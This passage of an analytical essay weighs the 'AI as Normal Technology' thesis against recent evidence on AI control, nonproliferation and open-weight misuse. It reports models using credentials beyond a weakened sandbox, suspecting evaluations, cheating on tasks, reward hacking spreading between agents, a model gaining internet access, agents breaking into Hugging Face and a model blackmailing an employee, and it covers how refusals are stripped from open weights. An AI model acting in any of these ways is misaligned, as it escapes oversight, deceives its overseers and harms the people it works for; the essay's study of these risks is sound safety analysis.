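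Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge both limits in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and say their well-known position could have influenced the research. They recruited some collaborators who did not share their views and want to include opponents next time. Newer models have come out since the experiment. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still described a growing gap between AI's performance on easy-to-check tasks and on open-ended ones, and planned to repeat the test regularly.

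The newsletter post relies on Amdahl's law to explain why the gap matters. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole becomes faster by this factor:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI does 90% of the work at that speed, the job goes about nine times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect persistent bottlenecks, such as limited computing power, data that developers can get only from real-world experiments, and others that nobody will notice until progress reaches them. They expect fast gains on narrow tasks but no intelligence explosion.

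We can't tell from the law how large *a* is or whether it will stay the same. Every improvement in judgement or creativity would turn some of the slow work into fast work. AI as Normal Technology also does not settle whether recursive self-improvement requires open-ended research of this kind. A laboratory might get a long way by having people choose the research questions and agents do everything else. That would be consistent with both METR's estimate and the rejected papers.

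None of this amounts to the discontinuity that Narayanan and Kapoor said might overturn their framework, but a doubling of speed would already make control harder. A monitoring system tuned to last year's models would be out of date in half the time, and a hospital that needs two years to learn how a system fails would see twice as much change in those years. In July 2026, Narayanan said people should take recursive self-improvement seriously but he was not losing much sleep over it. METR's assessment, published four months later, is a reason to take it more seriously, at least inside the laboratories.

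### How models behave when a check is weak

Four sets of findings from the last months of 2026 concern models' behaviour more than their ability. They are easy to misread, because neither good nor bad behaviour by a model proves whether control works.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Mythos 5.2. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low.

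The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement in the model's conduct, but it is little evidence about control, because the test was designed to find out what the model would do when control was poor. A rate of 3.1%, or about one scenario in 32, is still a reason to build a proper sandbox.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would otherwise, but testers can no longer assume that it will. This makes audits before deployment a weaker tool of control.

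The possibility that a model behaves differently when it identifies a test is less of a problem for gradual trials like the one Utah required of its prescribing system. The patients are real, so even the early stage of the trial is actual work. A good record there is evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary low-stakes work, whether or not it identifies that work as a test. It might still behave differently when more depends on its decisions.

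In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated in its tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google has models near both ends of this range, so knowing which company made a model is not a safe guide to how it behaves.

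These numbers measure intent alignment, since a cheating agent is not doing what its user meant. They show that, at least on such tests, specialist developers can achieve alignment but don't get it automatically. They also give some support to the normal-technology view of markets, because buyers who can compare cheating rates can choose an agent that cheats less, which gives developers with bad scores a reason to improve. But models with very high cheating rates were still on sale, and before the tracker appeared, buyers would have had trouble telling them from the others.

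Even an agent with the best rate needs some controls. If it faced 100 situations like Gray Swan's, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating in each, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The scenarios are probably more tempting than most office work, so the real figure should be lower, but a company that runs thousands of agents would still need to catch the cases of cheating.

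Those exceptions may not be independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

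This finding is the most damaging of the four to the case for control without alignment, because that case relies heavily on layered safeguards. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 5% of bad actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same action only 0.25% of the time. If the second checker copies the first, the rate stays at 5% and the second layer adds nothing. Vaid studied agents that work together, not dedicated checkers, so the result may not carry over completely, but it still suggests that each additional AI system shouldn't be counted as a separate safeguard. The difference between 44% and 2% also suggests that an organisation could reduce the problem by limiting which agents see one another's work, just as an accountancy firm keeps auditors apart from the staff they audit.

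OpenAI's experience in September 2026 is the clearest case of control both failing and working. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause of some training a month earlier, according to Axios. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a written safety case (an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

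The barrier between the model and the internet failed, but people then stopped the work, and the company repaired the barrier before starting again. This is an excellent example of the safety engineering Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The halt system is a circuit breaker, and staged reviews are an ordinary way to establish that a product can be trusted. However, OpenAI chose to stop, and nobody outside the company had the power to make it. Losing eleven days is a considerable setback for a leading laboratory in a race, and a rival in the same position might choose not to stop. A halt order also cannot bring back anything that a model has already sent out.

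In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) argues that the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's blackmail of an employee reveal a limit on AI's abilities. He thinks a truly general intelligence would notice when a plan had become absurd and question it, whereas language models only continue a story that someone else has begun. He may be right about what goes on in the models, but it made no difference to Hugging Face whether the agents were rebellious or thoughtless. His account does affect the choice of remedy, because an agent that never questions its task needs firm limits on what it can reach, even when its instructions are harmless.

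### Does control work only at an early stage?

The AI Futures Project expects control to work while AI is close to human level, so it would not be surprised that control has mostly held so far. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It compares AI to a hostile spy agency only for the later period, when AI is far more capable.

The comparison rests on an argument that ordinary computer security works because defenders can make three assumptions. They can be certain which of their own tools, such as spam filters, will not work against them. Attackers will spend less on them than a hostile state would. And an attacker who escapes the police still cannot abolish the law that protects his victims. The AI Futures Project thinks that none of these assumptions would hold against a hostile superintelligence, and that people would then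 need to make sure the system did not want to harm them.

The evidence from 2026 weakens the first two assumptions but not the third. Vaid's agents are a reason to doubt the first, because an organisation that uses AI to check AI can no longer be sure that its tools will stay honest. The second is weakening because capable models reduce the resources needed for a determined attack. The third still holds completely, since OpenAI switched its models off and no AI system has come near the kind of power that would let it escape the legal order. This is roughly what the AI Futures Project means by an early stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to see it at any stage, so the present record does not show which of them is right.

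Proponents of the normal-technology view reply that many limits on an AI's power are external and remain as it becomes more capable. A model that redesigned itself overnight would still need computers, electricity, money, permission to act and knowledge that nobody has yet. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that discovering how a drug or an economic policy works will probably require experiments on people, and that societies will not and should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. It notes that self-driving cars took more than two decades to learn what a simulation could have taught in hours if mistakes on the road had been harmless.

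The AI Futures Project attributes this obstacle to the inefficient way today's AI learns. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours of practice. An AI that learned at least as efficiently as a person would need far fewer experiments, and developers already have hundreds of millions of conversations a day from which it could learn about society. The group also expects a superintelligence to help its owners overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

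Better learning can shorten some delays but not all of them. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, no matter how capable the researcher is. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to say that external limits will slow AI's benefits to medicine and the economy. Those limits offer much less protection against a system that does harm, because an agent can do things like copy a company's files without a clinical trial.

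The outside limits that matter most for control are permissions, passwords and access to computers. Their strength depends on secure software and sound human judgement. The mathematics results suggest that AI may become much better than people at finding software flaws, and the quiz experiment suggests that it can already mislead people in some settings. These limits lie outside the model, as the normal-technology view holds, but how well they work depends partly on how capable the model is.

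Defenders can use capable AI too. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment meant to hold them. This is sensible, because few people could search for weaknesses as thoroughly, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defensive use. But the strength of the containment then depends partly on whether those models report every weakness they find. OpenAI can reduce that dependence by using several unrelated systems and by planting known faults to see whether the models report them. It cannot remove the dependence entirely unless people, or simpler tools they fully understand, can do the same search.

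## Why does the thesis reject nonproliferation?

Permissions and monitoring can protect an organisation from its own AI, but not from someone outside it who attacks with a capable model. Governments could keep such models away from most people through export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute powerful models, or bans on open-weight release. Narayanan and Kapoor reject these nonproliferation policies, with limited exceptions, and want governments to invest in resilience instead.

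### The case for restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They begin with the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more. If it helps attackers more, they would restrict it when the damage could be catastrophic, but consider restriction debatable when the damage would stay local.

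"Superintelligence Strategy" classes engineering viruses and attacking critical infrastructure as catastrophic uses of AI. An engineered virus copies itself, so it can spread while researchers are still looking for a cure. Power grids and water plants often run software that goes unpatched for years, because the equipment can't be stopped or the software's maker has gone out of business. Defenders have to fix every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. The paper cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. It warns of what a similar group could do with step-by-step help from an AI.

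Their aim is narrower than it may sound. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, not from China, and they think it implausible that a company could protect a model from a superpower's spies. They propose three kinds of measure:

- Governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and a chip that crossed a forbidden border could disable itself.
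- Companies would guard their models' weights against thieves and disloyal staff, and countries would agree not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
- Companies that host models would train them to refuse terrorists' requests, filter what goes in and out, and verify the identity of researchers who need dangerous capabilities.

Publication worries Hendrycks and colleagues more than espionage does, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

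In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI, but asks what follows if it is wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." Three weeks earlier, Thompson (2026) had described a new mood of "paranoid caution" in the industry after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for general release.

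Thompson's main point is that AI develops abilities its developers did not foresee. He thinks this makes it different from earlier general-purpose technologies and justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. This is a real problem for resilience, because nobody can build a specific defence against an ability that nobody predicted. A government with the power to hold back models could still block one over any danger that testers found in time.

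### Would restriction work?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because they doubt it is feasible. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that many organisations publish the complete code, data and methods behind capable models. The cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state or a very rich company, so restriction would take "unprecedented levels of international coordination". Better methods and cheaper hardware then allow poorer actors to develop equally capable models.

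Narayanan and Kapoor add that malicious actors can ignore licensing requirements. This objection has less force against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose licences would bind chip sellers, because a malicious actor would still have to find a seller willing to break the law. The objection succeeds if there are suppliers the law cannot reach. Governments could also monitor the data centres where developers train models, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to become impractical as training gets cheaper, and enforcement to become increasingly draconian.

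In their 2026 reply to Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of those weapons has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The policy was still partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. They add that governments had to build the nuclear regime only once, while each new digital technology with dangerous uses would bring demands for new powers.

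Narayanan and Kapoor's other worry about feasibility is that nonproliferation is brittle. A policy that relies on one chokepoint fails all at once if someone leaks a model's weights or discovers a much cheaper way to train. The damage would be worse in a society that had neglected its other defences. But governments can restrict a technology without neglecting those defences. They control uranium and also install radiation detectors at ports, and they could likewise restrict some AI models while paying hospitals to secure their computers. The argument is therefore strong against relying on nonproliferation alone, but weaker against using it alongside other defences.

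### How long does a capability stay out of reach?

Narayanan and Kapoor told Thompson that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Raschka (2026) tested this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between it and the first publicly available proprietary model with an equal or higher score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days earlier. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

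Other measurements find longer lags for open models. The research group Epoch AI collects its measurements in *Open-weight models*. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, 8 of which have questions that are not public.

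| Source | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best model overall (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days a month later |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best US model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
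| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimate of "a few months" is therefore about right for general ability but somewhat too short for hacking, which matters more for misuse. Results on private benchmarks suggest that public ones may overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers tune their models to public tests. The table also compares only published models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make their real lead longer.

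These lags arose while developers were free to publish their weights, so they show how little delay company secrecy and chip controls have caused, but not how much a ban on open release would cause. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that real enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models and even access to capable models hosted on companies' own servers. They object to a policy that strict mainly because of its drawbacks.

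A ban would also have to include China. If only the United States had banned open release, Amazon Ergo would not have been available to download, but the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro still would have been. Hendrycks and colleagues think that China could be persuaded. They point out that the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation, and argue that no major power gains from letting terrorists have an AI with the skills of an expert virologist. This is a plausible basis for a narrow agreement about biology, but less so for a ban on models that are good at hacking, because those models are also good at ordinary programming, which Chinese companies want to sell.

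### Training costs and chips

Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Matching an existing model's capability is much cheaper. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a capability score of 150.0, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, a score of 148.2. Training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation, though the computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

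Epoch AI converts computation into money with this formula:

cost = C / (P × u × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

C is the number of operations in the training run, P is a chip's peak number of operations per second, and u is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. Epoch AI puts P at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ and estimates C for Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴. If the chips ran at a third of their peak and cost $2 an hour each to rent, the run would have taken about 4.9 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for 100 days, and cost about $10 million.

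That covers only the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments. A competitor who learns from the leader what works can skip many of these experiments, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the spread of knowledge lowers the barrier.

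Ten million dollars is little for a government or a large company but a lot for most criminals, who would also need skilled engineers and 2,000 chips. But a criminal has no reason to train a model when he can download one, and the chips he needs to run it are much easier to get. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains powerful models, but they do little to stop people from using models that others have published.

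Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck goes too far for training. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions. He also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Smuggling on that scale is evidence that export controls can be evaded, but also suggests that Chinese buyers badly want chips they cannot get legally.

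Chips are still a weaker bottleneck than uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance. This is good evidence that more chips produce better models, but not that a dangerous level of ability will always require as many chips as it does now. Each year's improvements let developers reach the same level of AI with less hardware, whereas a bomb needs a substantial amount of fissile material however much its designers learn.

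The falling cost matters more for some kinds of attack than for others. In cybersecurity, defenders improve too, so last year's model may fail against software that this year's model has repaired. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way. If a model can help someone make a dangerous virus today, it will probably still be able to in three years, when it may run on a home computer. The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

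Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioweapons are a real risk, but they don't consider them an AI risk any more than an internet risk. They would stop attackers from obtaining dangerous materials and equipment. This also relies on a chokepoint, but a physical one, and it works whether or not the attackers use AI.

### The price of a restriction that worked

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to restricting powerful AI even if every government agreed to do it and enforcement worked.

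"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would concentrate the AI market, and that more effective restrictions would concentrate it further. If thousands of products rely on the same model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access to leading models that safety research needs. Those companies, and the governments that license them, would also gain power over everyone else.

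The objection that nonproliferation would reduce competition has limited force against Hendrycks and colleagues, because they do not want to license AI developers. They think good practice changes too fast for most agencies to keep up, and would rather make developers partly liable when someone uses their models to cause serious harm. A ban on publishing models with expert virology skills would leave room for many competing companies, but requiring a licence for every powerful model might not.

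Nonproliferation would also deprive defenders of tools. In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers discover them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and are free to download, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

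In a more recent example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the dispute that followed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

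Hendrycks and colleagues would give verified researchers and companies access that they would deny to anonymous users. That would answer much of the objection for a large software company with a security department, but less of it for a school or a small charity, which may not know it needs access until someone attacks it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is about liberty, and it builds on their principle that a state should not restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. In the reply to Thompson, they name three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

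- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of expected harm and not harm that has already occurred. This is harder to justify if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

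An intervention can count as extraordinary with only some of these marks, but each one it has means it needs stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and consider export controls on chips modest. A ban on open-weight models would have the first two marks but not necessarily the third, because a legislature could pass it after an ordinary debate. The first mark would also apply less if open-weight models began to cause serious and well-documented harm.

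Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it contain a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also acknowledge a contrary case, in which Americans accepted wider surveillance by the FBI after terrorists began to use dynamite.

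Encryption is a convenient example for the thesis because it mainly protects the people who use it. Hendrycks and colleagues would let such a technology spread freely under their own test. The comparison is a good warning about how governments behave when they fear a technology, but it can't show whether a model with an expert's knowledge of viruses is more like encryption or dynamite.

### Nonproliferation as a mindset

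Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "nonproliferation" much more broadly than most people do. They rank those who could control an AI system from most to least central: governments, model developers, application developers, deploying organisations, and users. In the nonproliferation mindset, control belongs as high on this list as possible, whereas in the resilience mindset it usually belongs as low as possible.

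A company can practise nonproliferation without any law requiring it. "AI as Normal Technology" gives several examples. A developer might make a model "forget" knowledge that has both good and bad uses, or limit fine-tuning, the further training that lets a customer adapt a finished model to a particular job. It might let a model make its own safety decisions because it trusts the model more than the users, and give the model access to private data, such as a user's search history, to help it judge intentions. It might also run large "AI organizations" of its own alongside ordinary firms, instead of supplying agents to those firms.

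"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safeguards built into the model make AI more dangerous in the long run because they give AI systems more autonomy and access to resources, which turn capability into power. This is a good argument against safeguards that involve trusting the model or giving it private data. It does not apply to making a model forget information or limiting fine-tuning, because a model does not gain power when it loses knowledge about viruses or when customers are prevented from retraining it.

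Another drawback of the broad definition is that many of the arguments against export controls and licences do not apply to a decision by a single company. A developer can remove dangerous material from its own model without a treaty, inspectors or any restriction on its competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor can still object that defenders may need the missing knowledge, or that a customer should decide how to adapt a model. But these are disadvantages to weigh for each capability, and they are much smaller when a developer removes the details of making a virus than when it removes the ability to find flaws in software.

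### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor made two concessions in their reply to Thompson that bring them closer to the advocates of restriction. They accepted that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could favour defenders by giving them longer to prepare.

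AISI describes the lag of open-weight models in the same way, as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Both sides therefore agree that delay has some value. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a chance to strengthen other defences, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists permanently.

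A delay is useful only if defenders use the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is a weakness of their own proposal. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their security. They say that the US federal government is not known for its competence at such work. Restrictions are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone, and because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would still rather repair the normal process of government, since later technologies will need it too.

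By August 2026, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking capabilities of some leading closed models. According to The Next Web, it reportedly did not cover open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

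## How cheap is it to turn a capable model to destructive ends?

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, but a downloaded model is not yet a working tool for an attack. Someone who wants an AI agent to do harm needs four things: access to a capable model, a way to stop it from refusing harmful requests, the skill that the attack requires, and enough reliability to finish a long task.

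| Cost | What the attacker needs | Does it resemble the alignment problem that developers face? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A model, and computers to run it on | No. It depends on what companies publish and what computing costs. |
| Reluctance | A model that does not refuse | No. Developers have to build refusals, while an attacker only has to undo them. |
| Skill | A model that applies all it knows to the attack | Yes. Developers also have to get a model to use its full ability on a user's task. |
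| Reliability | An agent that keeps to the plan for hours or days | Yes. Businesses want exactly this from the agents they buy. |

Intent alignment, like skill and reliability, is useful for good and bad aims alike. If developers find an easy way to make agents follow long instructions faithfully, a fraudster benefits much as a hospital does. He may not even have to copy the method, because the improvement comes with the model he downloads. If the problem stays hard, attackers will have to work with agents that lose track of the plan or do something nobody asked for. This argument suggests that alignment is about as easy to achieve for bad aims as for good ones, but it addresses only part of the difficulty an attacker faces.

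### Access and reluctance

Small open-weight models cost almost nothing to obtain and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest ones take so much computing and expertise to run and adapt that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

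An established criminal group could afford the computing power to run a very large model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. That is too much for a home computer, but at $2 an hour per chip, renting the chips would cost $70 an hour. Long tasks are also cheap. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

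The need for expertise is a more serious obstacle, but only one person has to overcome it. Tse and colleagues point out that a single modified copy can spread to many users.

People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards if they try hard enough, so technical defences can only make removal harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) start from this premise in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Their co-authors include both Dan Hendrycks, who argues for nonproliferation, and Rishi Bommasani, who founded STABL with Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper reports that people have already adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

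Safeguards often do little to stop models from helping with hacking, so an attacker has little to remove. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July 2026, it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, since security testers ask for much the same things as criminals.

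### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, a team at the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The team removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's most effective methods. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could adapt such a model but not build one. This attacker is less capable than the adversaries in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, who train their own tools.

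Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High". A model at that level would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it about matched o3 on average. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

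In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and without hints neither model completed any of the five simulated networks. Most failures had nothing to do with security. The model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. So even an attacker with OpenAI's methods and a large budget could not add reliability that the original model lacked.

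Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI released it. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the test was much tougher than the usual one, which only measures how often a model refuses harmful requests in the form in which it was released. The researchers also acknowledged that they might have underestimated the danger, for example because they used little specialised training data and only simple software around the model.

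A larger problem is that the estimate applies to one model at one time. It compares gpt-oss with what attackers could already get, so many releases could each add little but together reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves. They expect that even small open models may eventually cross the "High" threshold, and they call for wider investment in making society resilient, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy.

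### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can make it harder to give a model a dangerous skill by leaving the material that teaches it out of the training data. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about biology that could be used in weapons. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

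The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The best safeguards that developers add after initial training resist less than a tenth as much, and usually fail within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that ten thousand training steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the bottleneck would be good training material. The documents in their experiment were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests. Material for a real weapon would probably be harder to assemble and require experts.

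Filtering has other limits. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, so filtering protects best against attackers who don't already have the information. These may also be the least capable attackers. No defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also far smaller than current ones, and the researchers measured their knowledge mostly with multiple-choice questions.

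OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not gone through the same reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This may be because halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on details of the filtering that developers rarely publish. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work at all for skills, such as hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones.

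In October 2026, Moonshot tried to keep a model from learning to hack. According to Maier, the company had noticed that its models got better at exploiting software flaws as it gave them more general training. It traced the skill to security material in its data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a report for The Next Web, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

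| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the skill seems to have come with general programming ability, which no company would give up. The removal still put the released model behind DeepSeek's on this test, so Moonshot did not give attackers a better tool than they could already download. But it did not protect anyone from an attacker who chose DeepSeek's model. Moonshot's figures describe the model as released and don't measure how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore.

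Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. The rule sets no fixed limit, because open models may follow the best closed models as those improve. Tse and colleagues recommend more caution with open models than with closed ones, because a developer cannot add protections after release. They would also consider how well society can withstand an attack. By that standard, whether a release is acceptable could depend on whether hospitals have repaired their software by then.

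### Reliability comes with ordinary progress

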